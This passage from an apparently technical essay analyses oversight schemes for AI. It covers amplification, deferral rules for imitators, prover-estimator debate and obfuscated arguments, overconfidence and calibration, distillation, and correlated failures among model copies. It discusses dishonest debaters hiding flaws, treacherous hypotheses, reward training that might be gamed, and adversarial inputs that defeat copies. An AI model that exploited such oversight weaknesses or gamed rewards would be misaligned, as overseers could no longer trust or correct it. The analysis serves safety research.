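Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, suggested a cheaper rule for demonstrators who never act at random and choose between two actions. Suppose treacherous hypotheses have a total starting weight of at most ε, and the true one has at least δ. (Here ε is a weight, not a failure rate.) The imitator takes an action if the surviving hypotheses that favour it outweigh the others by more than ε, or if no hypothesis favours the alternative. Otherwise it asks. The number of questions is then roughly

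log(1/ε) + ε/δ

With ε at 1 per cent and δ at 0.01 per cent, this comes to about 100 questions, compared with up to 10,000 if the number were 1/δ. Christiano agreed that the rule solved the problem for predictable demonstrators, and expected the number of questions for unpredictable ones to grow as the square of ε/δ. Both formulas depend on ε/δ, whose size is unknown.

The required safety margin also increases the number of questions the model must ask. Christiano argued that keeping the risk of catastrophe within a factor of 1 + ε of the human's takes at least on the order of 1/ε questions, where ε here is the margin, and that a large tree of N steps might need a margin of 1/N. With that margin, if each step multiplies the risk by 1 + 1/N, all N steps together multiply it by at most about 2.7. For a ten-level tree of 29,524 questions, the human would have to make at least tens of thousands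 of decisions. Cohen doubted that a looser margin would be safe.

Computation may be a bigger obstacle than human time. This method has to compare every plausible model, whereas a practical learning system usually trains and runs only one. Christiano warned that running many hypotheses could multiply the computation needed for each answer by ε/δ. Kosoy proposed training a modest number of networks from different random starting points and asking for help when they disagree. Hubinger replied that networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike, in which case their agreement would provide little information.

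Another rule is to ask whenever the human's next action is expected to teach the model more than a set amount. Nobody can calculate this quantity exactly for a large model, and if an approximation underestimates it, the model will act alone when it should have asked. Supporters of imitation argue that an approximation changes only how often the model asks, so it reduces efficiency but not safety. This is true if the approximation makes the model ask too often.

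Critics also object that imitating people wastes computation on irrelevant habits, which a system trained directly on a task can ignore. A predictor of human behaviour would also need expensive human data and might arrive later than a more dangerous kind of AI. The reply is that an imitator only needs to predict people in the situations they will face, and that an imperfect one will tend to drop the irrelevant habits before it drops what matters to the task. This reply is more plausible for H′, which predicts small decisions, than for a model meant to reproduce all of a person's work over several days.

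Deferral creates another problem when many systems use it. Christiano suggested that an unfamiliar event could make all the cautious systems stop at the same time. If they were defending computer networks during an attack, waiting for human answers could itself be dangerous.

### Asking in unfamiliar situations

A model could decide when to ask by measuring how far a new situation is from those it has already asked about, without comparing hypotheses. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied such a method in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, for tasks where one mistake may be irreparable. They measure success by multiplying the chances of avoiding disaster at each step, so a low average error rate is not enough.

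They first prove that, in general, an agent must either keep asking at a steady rate or, in the worst case, be almost certain to cause a disaster, even if the human would always avoid one. Two further assumptions remove this dilemma. The human's behaviour must belong to a known class that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless, and an action that the human recommends in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar ones. Both the agent's extra risk over the whole run, compared with the human's, and the share of steps on which it asks can then fall towards zero.

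*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents that must both avoid disaster and perform well. The agent starts with no knowledge of its surroundings and never resets, yet its average performance approaches the human's while it asks for help less and less often.

Measuring similarity is easier than maintaining a full set of hypotheses, but progress can be very slow when situations differ in many ways. If situations vary along n dimensions, the bound on the agent's total shortfall over T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Over a million steps, the bound on the average shortfall falls by a factor of about 32 when n is 1, but by less than 2 when n is 10. Some tasks also break the similarity assumption. For example, a routine log entry and one that records a break-in can differ by a single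 character.

### An estimator that only has to know how unsure to be

A model may detect that an argument contains a mistake without being able to find it, so it cannot identify which step to hand to a person. This problem, known as obfuscated arguments, affects both amplification and debate, a related method in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a person judges.

Suppose x is the product of two very large primes. A quick test can show that x is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater can claim that x is prime, divide the numbers below x into ten ranges, and say that none of them contains a factor. At least one of these ten claims is false, but neither debater can tell which. In the original form of debate, the honest opponent has to pick a false one to win.

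In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) changed the opponent's job to estimating probabilities. One system, the prover, gives an answer and splits it into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then challenges one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate moves to that subclaim. At the last subclaim, the protocol compares the estimator's probability with a human judgement.

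The prover earns a reward when the estimator's numbers are inconsistent in the direction the prover predicted, and the estimator loses the same amount. The possible reward grows as the debate gets closer to the human check. An estimator that gives a dishonest number for the main claim must therefore either keep giving dishonest numbers until the human check exposes them or contradict its earlier numbers along the way. An honest prover earns a reward in both cases.

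If exactly one of ten subclaims is false and nobody knows which, the estimator can give each a 10 per cent chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true subclaim, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point, so the prover earns almost nothing even though the estimator never found the flaw.

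The estimator must also state how the subclaims are related. If ten subclaims are independent and each has a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all are true is about 35 per cent. If the estimator knows that exactly one of the ten is false, but not which one, each could still have a 90 per cent chance of being true, but the chance that all are true is zero.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average reward low using not much more computation than the prover does. The estimates can be wrong on some questions, as long as this prover cannot, on average, distinguish them from the truth. But the computation they prove sufficient grows as 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. For ten subclaims that factor is about a billion, so the splits have to be small.

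### Arguments that survive small errors

To let an honest prover win, the protocol also requires the prover's argument to be stable, meaning that small changes to the probabilities of its subclaims don't overturn the conclusion. Otherwise, an estimator could cast doubt on a true claim by slightly changing the probability of each subclaim.

Suppose each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, and the errors may be related in any way. A split is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion is then wrong with probability at most ρε. If ten subclaims must all be true, ρ is 10, because if each is wrong 1 per cent of the time and no two are ever wrong together, the conclusion is wrong 10 per cent of the time.

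Arguments from many pieces of evidence can be much more stable. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion follows the majority. A quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of all the studies, would have to be wrong to reverse the conclusion. This gives ρ = 4, so a 1 per cent chance of error in each study creates at most a 4 per cent chance of reversing the conclusion, however many studies there are.

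In this protocol, ρ has much the same role as N·s in the earlier model of error growth. But ρ allows for the worst possible pattern of errors, so it can't fall below 1 for any conclusion that depends on its subclaims. Stability therefore slows the growth of errors but doesn't stop it. Over five levels, an error could grow by a factor of 1,024 if ρ is 4, or 100,000 if it is 10. The amount of training grows in the same proportion, since developers need on the order of ρᵈ debates, where d is the number of levels, before the rewards give a useful signal.

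If the prover knows only unstable arguments for a true claim, the protocol may reject the claim. The system then loses a correct answer, but this does not make it easier for a dishonest prover to win. Answering "I don't know" involves the same tradeoff, except that here both debaters may know the lost answer to be right.

The 2025 version of the proof defined stability incorrectly. It used the probability of each subclaim given the earlier ones, whereas the corrected version of July 2026 uses the overall probability of each subclaim. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) summarise the first version in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, where a stable argument is one in which 90 per cent confidence in each subclaim justifies, say, 95 per cent confidence in the main claim. They note that enough independent evidence makes such arguments possible, but that a human judge may be unable to tell whether the evidence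 is independent.

Beth Barnes, who described the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, objected that this definition excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof whose steps must all be correct. The corrected definition admits such arguments with a large ρ, so the objection now concerns the resources they require. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check mathematical subclaims and using debate only for those that rest on less exact evidence. Many safety assessments could fit neither category, because they involve a long chain of necessary steps that no computer can check.

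A predictable human bias would be a problem even with a stable argument, because the prover could steer the debate towards claims that the judge gets wrong. Irving called this "a big issue" and hoped better protocols could reduce the damage.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) made the first attempt to train language models this way. They used models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and questions about long passages of text. After each set of debates, they trained the estimator to reduce the squared difference between its probabilities and a stronger model's verdicts. The estimator's calibration did not reliably improve. The smallest model's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, and in a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimates were close to 50 per cent at every level. The provers hardly changed either, and often produced subclaims that had little to do with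 the original question.

Guan and Hou argue that small models alone do not explain the failure, and attribute it to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what this kind of training can learn. Their experiments cannot separate these two explanations, because every model was small, the debates were shallow and the stronger model's verdicts were noisy. They also did not test deliberately obfuscated arguments. They propose training the estimator alone on clear, checkable subclaims until its probabilities are reliable, and only then training a prover against it.

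## Whether a model trained to imitate people is overconfident

A model can hand its doubtful steps to a person only if it can tell which steps are doubtful. H′ learns when to ask by imitating H, so it asks about as often as H did and in the same kinds of situations. If H had knowledge or skills that H′ lacks, H′ will ask too rarely and will answer as confidently as H would.

### Knowledge that the transcripts leave out

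Suppose H advises offices on securing their routers. Newer routers need a software update, and older ones need replacing. H has visited every office and knows which kind each one has, so none of H's transcripts contains the subquestion "Which router is it?" The written questions don't include this information either. If 70 per cent of the offices have newer routers, H recommends an update in 70 per cent of the transcripts and replacement in the other 30 per cent.

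Let x be what H writes and h the fact H knew while writing it. H′ sees x but not h, so the best it can learn is an average over the possible values of h:

P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h)

This comes to 1 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.3 = 0.7 for the update and 0 for the subquestion, which H asks in neither case. Drawing x from P(x) gives the same results as drawing h from P(h) and then x from P(x | h). In effect, H′ picks a type of router at random and then answers as H would after seeing that router.

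The advice from H′ suits the office 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), or 70 per cent if H′ always gives the more common answer. The advice expresses no doubt, because H′ imitates H, who had none. One subquestion to a copy of X that could read the equipment list would have settled which advice suited the office.

In one sense H′ is well calibrated, because it gives "update" a probability of 70 per cent and H writes "update" 70 per cent of the time. But that probability describes what H would write, and a reader who sees only the finished answer never learns it. The rule that Cohen and colleagues proposed doesn't help here, because the hypotheses that fit H's transcripts would all predict the same 70–30 split and no question from H.

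Separate copies of H′ can also guess differently. If three copies each write one part of a plan, all three assume the same type of router only 37 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, the plan updates the routers in one part and replaces them in another, which H would never do.

Missing skills cause the same problem as missing facts. H can work out 80 × 19 mentally, so H never passes it to a copy of X. An H′ that can't do the multiplication reliably won't pass it on either, even if it has all the information H has.

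Developers could try to write everything H knows into the question, but they would probably miss something, because people rely on so much unstated knowledge, and the output wouldn't show what was missing. IDA leaves less unstated, because H starts each step from a written question and written sub-answers. Developers could reduce the problem further by giving H only questions about offices H has never visited. H would then have to ask about the router, and H′ would learn to ask too. But the transcripts would still leave out H's general knowledge and skill.

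The reverse can happen when the model has information that the person lacks. If H always asks whether an unusual log format is normal, H′ will produce the same question, even if it could recognise the format from its earlier training. Its answer will be no better than H's, because its task is to predict H. The unnecessary questions waste calls and may lead developers to underestimate the model, but they are usually less dangerous than too few questions. The same H′ might produce too few questions about routers and too many about log files. Making H′ more capable would not fix either fault, because training rewards it for matching H's habits regardless of what information it has.

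### Models that treat their own output as evidence

A guess does more harm when the model bases later predictions on it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is, so in records of the expert's choices the opened box always contains the prize. A model trained on these records, but not told where the prize is, chooses a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that this box holds the prize, although the real chance is 50 per cent.

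Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the outcome. For someone watching the expert, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The factor P(a | θ) belongs there because the expert knew θ when choosing a. If the model chose a without knowing θ, the choice carries no information about θ, and the factor has to go:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The notation do(a) marks the action as an intervention, meaning that the model took it rather than observed the expert taking it. With this formula, the model learns from the effects of its actions but not from the fact that it took them.

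Ortega and colleagues simulated the difference with a five-armed slot machine. The best arm paid out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert pulled the best arm 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. In three runs of 20 pulls each, a model that counted its own pulls as evidence found the best arm in one run and mostly pulled a wrong arm in the other two. In one of those, it pulled the same wrong arm 19 times.

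The model got stuck because every losing pull doubled its odds that the arm it had just pulled was the best. Pulling the arm multiplied those odds by six (0.6/0.1), while getting no payout divided them by only three (0.75/0.25). Under the corrected formula, a losing pull cuts the odds to a third, and in all three runs the corrected model was mostly pulling the best arm by the end.

H′ can make the same mistake within one transcript. Suppose it writes "How do we update the newer routers?" H would have written that only in an office with newer routers, so H′ then treats the newer type as certain. A copy of X replies that it can find no update for this device, which is, say, five times as likely if the router is old. The chance that the router is new should fall from 70 per cent to about 32 per cent, but an H′ that treats its own question as evidence keeps it at 100 per cent.

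The imitator designed by Cohen and colleagues avoids this error because it doesn't change the weights of its hypotheses in response to its own actions. An ordinary language model needs different training. Ortega and colleagues propose that the model predict the expert's action, then act itself. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, then reveals what they would have done at that point. The loss depends on how much probability the model gave to the expert's action, but the sequence continues from the model's action.

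Stored demonstrations can't replace the expert. If the model opens box 2 and the record shows the expert opening box 1, the record doesn't show what would have happened after opening box 2. Another record that starts with box 2 may come from a case in which the prize was somewhere else, and collecting more records doesn't solve this.

IDA has an advantage here because H takes part throughout training. In the 2018 procedure, H wrote whole transcripts. Instead, H′ could begin a transcript and H could write the next decision, although H would have to spend time reading the unfinished work. Even with this change, H′ would still make the first guess. In the box example, the corrected model still opens a box at random, but expects a prize only half the time.

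The effect is small when the model's observations reveal the hidden fact, as they would if the question named the router. Distillation may be the greater danger. Ortega and colleagues warn that retraining a model on data full of its own text reinforces its existing errors, and X trains entirely on answers that H′ produced using copies of X.

### How overconfident language models are

Language models first learn to predict text that people wrote, so if the hidden-knowledge argument is right, they should tend to sound overconfident. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with people on yes-or-no reasoning questions. An algorithm generated the questions, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. For each question, the model gave an answer and its estimate of the probability that the answer was right.

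All five models overestimated their accuracy, by between 20 percentage points (OpenAI's o1) and 60 (GPT-3.5). The people, recruited online, got 66 per cent of their questions right and on average thought they had got 70 per cent right. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were about as accurate as these people but far more overconfident. The models stated similar levels of confidence even though some were much more accurate than others.

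When people were completely sure, they were right 81 per cent of the time, and the three most accurate models did about as well. But the models' accuracy fell faster as confidence dropped. For each 10-point drop in stated confidence, accuracy fell by about 25 points for GPT-4o and o1, about 15 for Llama 3.1 and about 5 for people. With a 25-point fall, a model that is right 83 per cent of the time when its stated confidence is 100 per cent would be right only about 58 per cent of the time at 90 per cent. A system that deferred only when confidence was below 80 per cent would accept all the answers given at 90 per cent.

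Models and people were also unsure about different questions. The correlation between their average confidence on each question was only 0.08. A model that learned to ask for help on the questions where people ask would therefore ask on many of the wrong ones.

These results fit the hidden-knowledge argument but do not prove it. The models had further training after they learned to predict text, and the study can't separate the effects of the two stages. All five models are also old, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones. Sun and colleagues suggest that models are also overconfident because they can't notice what their training data left out. A person asked about a Roman emperor, by contrast, may realise that they know little Roman history.

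In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues let people revise their answers after seeing a model's answer. Their accuracy rose by 5.6 to 7 points, but their confidence rose more. Seeing the answer alone added 4.2 points of overconfidence to the 4 they started with. Seeing the model's stated confidence as well added 7.6 points, with no significant further gain in accuracy. In IDA, H reads answers from X at every step. If H trusts them too much, H′ will learn to do the same from the transcripts.

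### Doubt lost in distillation

Distillation also creates hidden knowledge, because the overseer reads several sub-answers before answering, while X has to produce the same answer in one call without them. If the overseer states 95 per cent confidence and is right 95 per cent of the time, X learns to state 95 per cent confidence even if it is right only 85 per cent of the time.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, studied a close parallel, in which a model learned from a copy of itself that had already seen the correct solution. They measured expressions of doubt by counting ten words, including "wait", "maybe" and "check". On 100 hard mathematics problems, the model used these words about 183 times per response without the solution and about 9 times with it. Having the solution also raised its accuracy from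 30 to 98 per cent and made its responses about a seventh as long.

They then trained the original 7-billion-parameter model on 800 correct responses of one kind or the other, and tested it on problems from mathematics competitions.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.8% | 92.2% |
| Correct responses written unaided | 51.0% | 90.9% |
| Correct responses written with the solution in view | 20.2% | 65.5% |

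Every response in both sets was correct, so wrong answers in the training data can't explain the fall in accuracy. The model had learned to write as if it had been given the solution, and it stopped to check its work much less often. To test whether expressing less doubt contributed to the fall, Kim and colleagues ran ordinary reward training with a penalty on the ten words. Accuracy fell again, but by less than when the model learned from a copy that had been given the solution.

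In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), largely the same researchers trained each of four models on 800 of its own solutions, written without expressions of doubt. All four got worse on AIME 2024. The strongest model fell from 50 to 30 per cent, and the one that lost the largest share of its score fell from 16.7 to 3.3 per cent. The test has only 30 problems, so the second drop was from five correct answers to one.

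Expressing doubt does not always help. In chemistry, the same kind of training made responses shorter and more accurate. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the task's narrow range, with the same six types of question in training and testing. In mathematics, training on 128 problems or fewer quickly raised scores on those problems but hurt performance on new ones. IDA is meant for a very wide range of questions, many unlike any in training, so it is closer to the case in which expressing less doubt hurt performance.

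The damage was greater when Kim and colleagues updated the teacher during training. Even with slow updates, responses were shorter and less accurate than with a fixed teacher. They describe this as a feedback loop, in which a more confident student becomes a more confident teacher. IDA has to update its teacher, because each new X becomes part of the next overseer.

These experiments measured accuracy and the wording of responses, not calibration. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, looked more directly at how much a model's answers vary. They trained ten small language models (the students) on the responses of a slightly larger one (the teacher) to biomedical questions. The usual method gives the student one sampled response per question. Students trained this way gave less varied answers than the teacher, as if the sampled response were the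 only plausible one.

This narrowing doesn't always happen. When Cui and Pei trained 20 students from the same starting point on the same outputs, each student's answers varied about as much as the teacher's. Simple classifiers trained on the teacher's most likely label were also about as uncertain as the teacher.

One proposed correction is to sample k responses from the teacher and average them, which divides the sampling variance of the training target by k. Another is to combine the teacher's estimate with the student's own, giving more weight to whichever varies less. If the teacher's variance is 1 and the student's is 4, the teacher's estimate gets a weight of 0.8 and the student's 0.2, and the combination has a variance of 0.8, lower than either alone.

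With five responses per question, both methods raised the average similarity between the students' answers and the correct ones from 0.319 to 0.365, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. They also reduced a measure of the errors that distillation adds, from 0.173 to 0.136 with averaging and 0.139 with weighting. Training on all five responses without averaging or weighting them raised similarity to 0.353, so much of the benefit came from sampling the teacher more than once.

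Weighting by variance could backfire in IDA. An X that gives the same wrong answer every time has no variance, so it would get all the weight, leaving none for the overseer's correction. Sampling the overseer several times is safer, but five responses per question would take five times as many calls to H′ and X.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests their factual knowledge with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The test's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model fails to answer correctly, including those it answers partially or not at all. At the end of October 2026, the two lowest rates were 4 per cent, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and 11 per cent, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

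The test also has a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68 per cent of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46, so it got about 22 per cent wrong, which implies a hallucination rate of roughly 70 per cent. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate and its net score of 54 imply that it got about 59 per cent right and under 5 per cent wrong. When Fable 5.1 gave a full answer, it was wrong about one time in four, compared with about one in fourteen for Carbon. An overseer that had to rely on every sub-answer would do better with Carbon, even though Carbon answered fewer questions correctly.

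Older results also show that knowledge does not determine how often a model guesses. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate of 40 models but had a hallucination rate of 88 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51 per cent, down from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. Both results come from an earlier version of the test, so they aren't directly comparable with the latest figures.

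All these models first learned to predict text, most of it written by people, so imitation alone can't explain why Gemini 4 Argon guesses on 4 per cent of the questions it fails to answer correctly and Claude Fable 5.1 on roughly 70 per cent. The difference most likely comes from later training, including how developers score answers. Artificial Analysis (2025) points out that a test with no penalty for wrong answers gives models, and the companies that train them, a reason to attempt every question. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses none, even a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right raises the expected score.

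If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50 per cent. To make a model answer only when it is at least 80 per cent sure, the penalty for a wrong answer has to be four points, and for 95 per cent it has to be 19. The right penalty for a question tree therefore depends on how many sub-answers must all be correct.

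A model can have a low hallucination rate without being well calibrated, since a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. The test also covers facts that a model either remembers or doesn't, whereas H′ has to judge whether it has split a problem well.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers can reward calibration directly by having the model state a confidence c with each answer and charging it (1 − c)² if the answer is right and c² if it is wrong. If the answer is right with probability p, the average charge is

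p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

which is lowest when c = p. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time pays 0.21 on average if it says 70 per cent and 0.29 if it says 99 per cent. A reward that depends only on whether the answer is right gives no such reason to report confidence honestly.

Developers can also correct the stated confidence without changing the answers. If X states 90 per cent confidence on a set of questions with known answers and gets 58 per cent of them right, developers can train it to state 58 per cent in such cases. The results from Sun and colleagues give some reason for hope, because the models' confidence, though far too high, fell on questions they were more likely to get wrong. But the relation between confidence and accuracy differed from model to model, so developers would have to measure it for each new X.

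Both methods require knowing which answers are right. IDA has no independent way to check this on hard questions, so the reward would have to compare X's answers with its overseer's. X's stated confidence would then come to match how often it agrees with the overseer. If it agrees 95 per cent of the time and the overseer is right 80 per cent of the time, X will report 95 per cent confidence while being right roughly 76 per cent of the time. Developers could instead use easier questions with known answers and hope that the calibration carries over, but both X and the overseer are least reliable on the harder questions.

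Training H′ with reward could teach it when to ask. Suppose a correct recommendation earns one point and each subquestion subtracts 0.05. Guessing the type of router earns 0.7 on average, and asking first earns 0.95, so H′ would learn to ask. But it would no longer be a pure imitator, and it might learn to earn the reward in ways that H would never approve of.

Developers usually limit this risk by penalising the model for moving away from the imitator it started as. The most common penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If H′ asks about the router 0.1 per cent of the time and training raises this to 50 per cent, the penalty is about 2.8. If training instead swaps the probabilities of the two recommendations, so that H′ recommends replacement 70 per cent of the time, the penalty is about 0.34. The penalty therefore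 discourages learning to ask much more strongly than learning to give worse advice. A better penalty would be small for new questions and large for other changes, but developers would have to find a way to separate the two.

### When a small error in the human model stays small

No method will make H′ a perfect model of H, so we need to know how much damage a small error can do. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied a related problem in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. A system that infers what a person wants by watching them act has to assume how people choose actions given their goals. Hong and colleagues asked how wrong the inferred goals can be if that assumption is slightly off.

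In the worst case, the inferred goals can be completely wrong. For any task with a continuous range of actions, and any set of observed actions, Hong and colleagues construct a person whose behaviour is as close as desired to the assumed model but whose real goals are far from the inferred ones. This person differs from the model only at the observed actions, which is unlikely to be true of a real person.

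Their second theorem gives a condition under which the error stays in proportion. Let θ* be the numbers that describe the person's real goals and θ̃ the ones the system infers. If the condition holds with strength c, then on average

‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D

where D is the KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the model of it, averaged over the situations the person meets. Halving D halves the limit on the squared error. The error itself falls more slowly, by about 30 per cent.

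The condition, called strong log-concavity, roughly means that people's choices respond to their goals in a consistent direction. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them choose vanilla. Many kinds of human bias satisfy the condition, including impatience and overestimating one's control over events, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task where it fails.

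In experiments by Hong and colleagues, better models of the person led to better inferences. In one experiment, ten people played the computer game Lunar Lander, trying to land a spacecraft on a pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers moved the assumed behaviour from near-perfect play towards these people's actual play, the error in the inferred position of the pad shrank. This was a favourable test, because the system had to infer only one number, and the record of how people played was itself a model trained by imitation.

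IDA doesn't infer goals in this way, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But the theorem suggests that small errors in H′ need not produce large ones in X, and it shows why overconfidence is especially harmful. Suppose H asks how the servers and routers interact 10 per cent of the time. If H′ gives this question a probability of 5 per cent, D is about 0.02. If H′ gives it a probability of only 0.01 per cent, D is about 0.6, and the limit on the squared error is nearly 30 times as high.

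More data would reduce that kind of error, but it can't supply facts that H′ never sees. In the router example, H's recommendation is certain once H knows the type of router, while the best H′ can do is split its probability 70–30. The average divergence between them is about 0.61, and it would stay there no matter how many transcripts H wrote.

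## Whether the copies fail independently or together

More copies of H′ can't supply the missing facts either. Voting and filtering work only if the copies go wrong on different occasions, so that the right answer is still the most common. If every copy gets some kind of question wrong, a vote will choose a wrong answer and a student will learn it.

### The same failure rate, spread differently

Suppose a model answers wrongly 5 per cent of the time on average. It might have a 5 per cent chance of failing on each question, fail every time on one question in twenty, or fail 80 per cent of the time on one question in sixteen. A test that reports only average accuracy would give the same result in all three cases. The table shows how often a majority vote among copies would be wrong in each case, assuming two candidate answers per question.

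| Where the failures fall | One copy | Three copies | Nine copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every question, 5% of the time | 5% | 0.7% | 0.003% |
| 5% of questions, every time | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 6.25% of questions, 80% of the time | 5% | 5.6% | 6.1% |

Voting corrects the first model's errors but doesn't help the second model. It makes the third worse, because on the hard questions a vote of three copies is wrong 90 per cent of the time and a vote of nine is wrong 98 per cent of the time. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that, in general, with enough samples the winning answer is almost always the one the model is more likely to give, right or wrong. A student that always gives its overseer's most likely answer acts like a vote with unlimited copies, so its failure rates in the three cases would be 0, 5 and 6.25 per cent.

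The correlation between two copies' failures, ρ, measures how much they share. Let p be the chance that a copy fails on a particular question and ε the average of p over all questions. Two copies both fail with probability ε² + Var(p), where Var(p) is the variance of p from question to question, and

ρ = Var(p) / (ε(1 − ε))

This is 0 for the first model, 1 for the second and about 0.79 for the third. A vote of three is wrong whenever the first two copies both fail, which happens at least ρε of the time, so it can't reduce failures by more than a factor of 1/ρ. If an answer depends on ten sub-answers, each vote has to cut failures about tenfold to keep the failure rate from rising, which a vote of three can't do if ρ is above 0.1.

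Larger votes can do better, depending on how the failures are spread across questions. If all the failures came from a few questions that each copy got wrong 40 per cent of the time, ρ would be about 0.4, but a large enough vote would remove nearly all of them.

On hard questions, real models can be much like the third one. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, asked two small language models 198 graduate-level science questions and took 64 answers to each. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6 per cent of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7 per cent for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2 to 36.9 per cent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 per cent for Llama, because a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70 points.

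Agreement among the copies was a poor guide to whether their answer was right. On the questions where Llama's copies agreed most, their answer was right only 28.6 per cent of the time, less often than where they agreed least. Confidence did not identify the right copy either. When a Qwen copy went against the majority, it typically still gave its chosen option odds of at least 700 million to one over the next most likely option. Both models are weak, and Llama was barely above chance, so agreement and confidence may mislead on fewer questions with stronger models.

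Sometimes no copy has the right answer. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) took 16 answers from each of three models on 150 questions. When the majority was wrong, the right answer was among the 16 only 43 per cent of the time. In the other cases, no method of choosing among the 16 could have found it.

Distilling a vote can also entrench a shared error. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this happens when a model is rewarded for matching its own majority answer. If the majority is wrong, training makes the wrong answer more likely, which gives it more votes next time. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) trained a chart-reading model on the majority vote among eight of its own answers. On chart types where the majority was already wrong, notably scatter plots, training reinforced the wrong answers, though the size of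 the effect varied.

### Failures that depend on the question

Christiano's voting scheme assumes that whether a copy is hostile doesn't depend on the question. A commenter on the proposal objected that some questions might almost always make a model fail. The obvious reply is that the first model handles only questions small enough to be safe, but the commenter found it unclear why a model that is safe on every such question would have any chance of turning hostile. Another comment was that combining three identical agents has no benefit.

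Christiano left such questions to security amplification, which aims to make the inputs that cause bad behaviour harder to find. A trick, a threat or a strange enough message might make a person behave badly, and it would do the same to a model that imitates the person well. If these inputs are hard enough to find, none will come up in practice.

He proposed meta-execution, in which no copy sees the whole input. Each copy looks at a small part, or at another copy's description of a part, and decides how to represent it. Suppose every copy fails when it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". If one copy handles each word and others work out how the words fit together, the system might understand the sentence without any copy reading the phrase.

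The copies can also choose their wording at random, so that an attacker can't control exactly what they write to one another. If the phrase then turns up in only 2 per cent of copies' work, the copies fail at random instead of all together, and a vote among three of them would reduce the failure rate to about 0.12 per cent. To succeed, the attacker would need an input that makes the copies produce the phrase despite the randomness.

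A wrong but very persuasive argument is harder to deal with. Copies could check separately whether each conclusion follows from its premises, but they might find the argument persuasive at that level too, and so might other copies that review their checks. Christiano was unsure whether an argument that passed all these checks should count as wrong.

Even if the method worked, it would remove only the weaknesses that came from the human, not any that training added to X. Christiano later said that meta-execution could not work on its own, but he still found the basic approach plausible.

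### How much different models' mistakes overlap

If copies of one model share too many errors, developers could use several different models instead, but this helps only if those models make different mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to measure how much models' mistakes overlap.

Counting how often two models agree isn't enough, because accurate models agree often just by being right. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, will be both right or both wrong on 82 per cent of questions. An earlier measure, error consistency, subtracts this chance agreement, but it also treats two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, counts agreement only when both models favour the same option, and it takes into account how much probability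 each gives to every option:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For two models that are each right 60 per cent of the time on questions with four options, chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4/3, or about 41 per cent. If they actually agree 65 per cent of the time, CAPA is about 0.4. A score of 0 means that they agree as often as independent models would, and 1 is the maximum.

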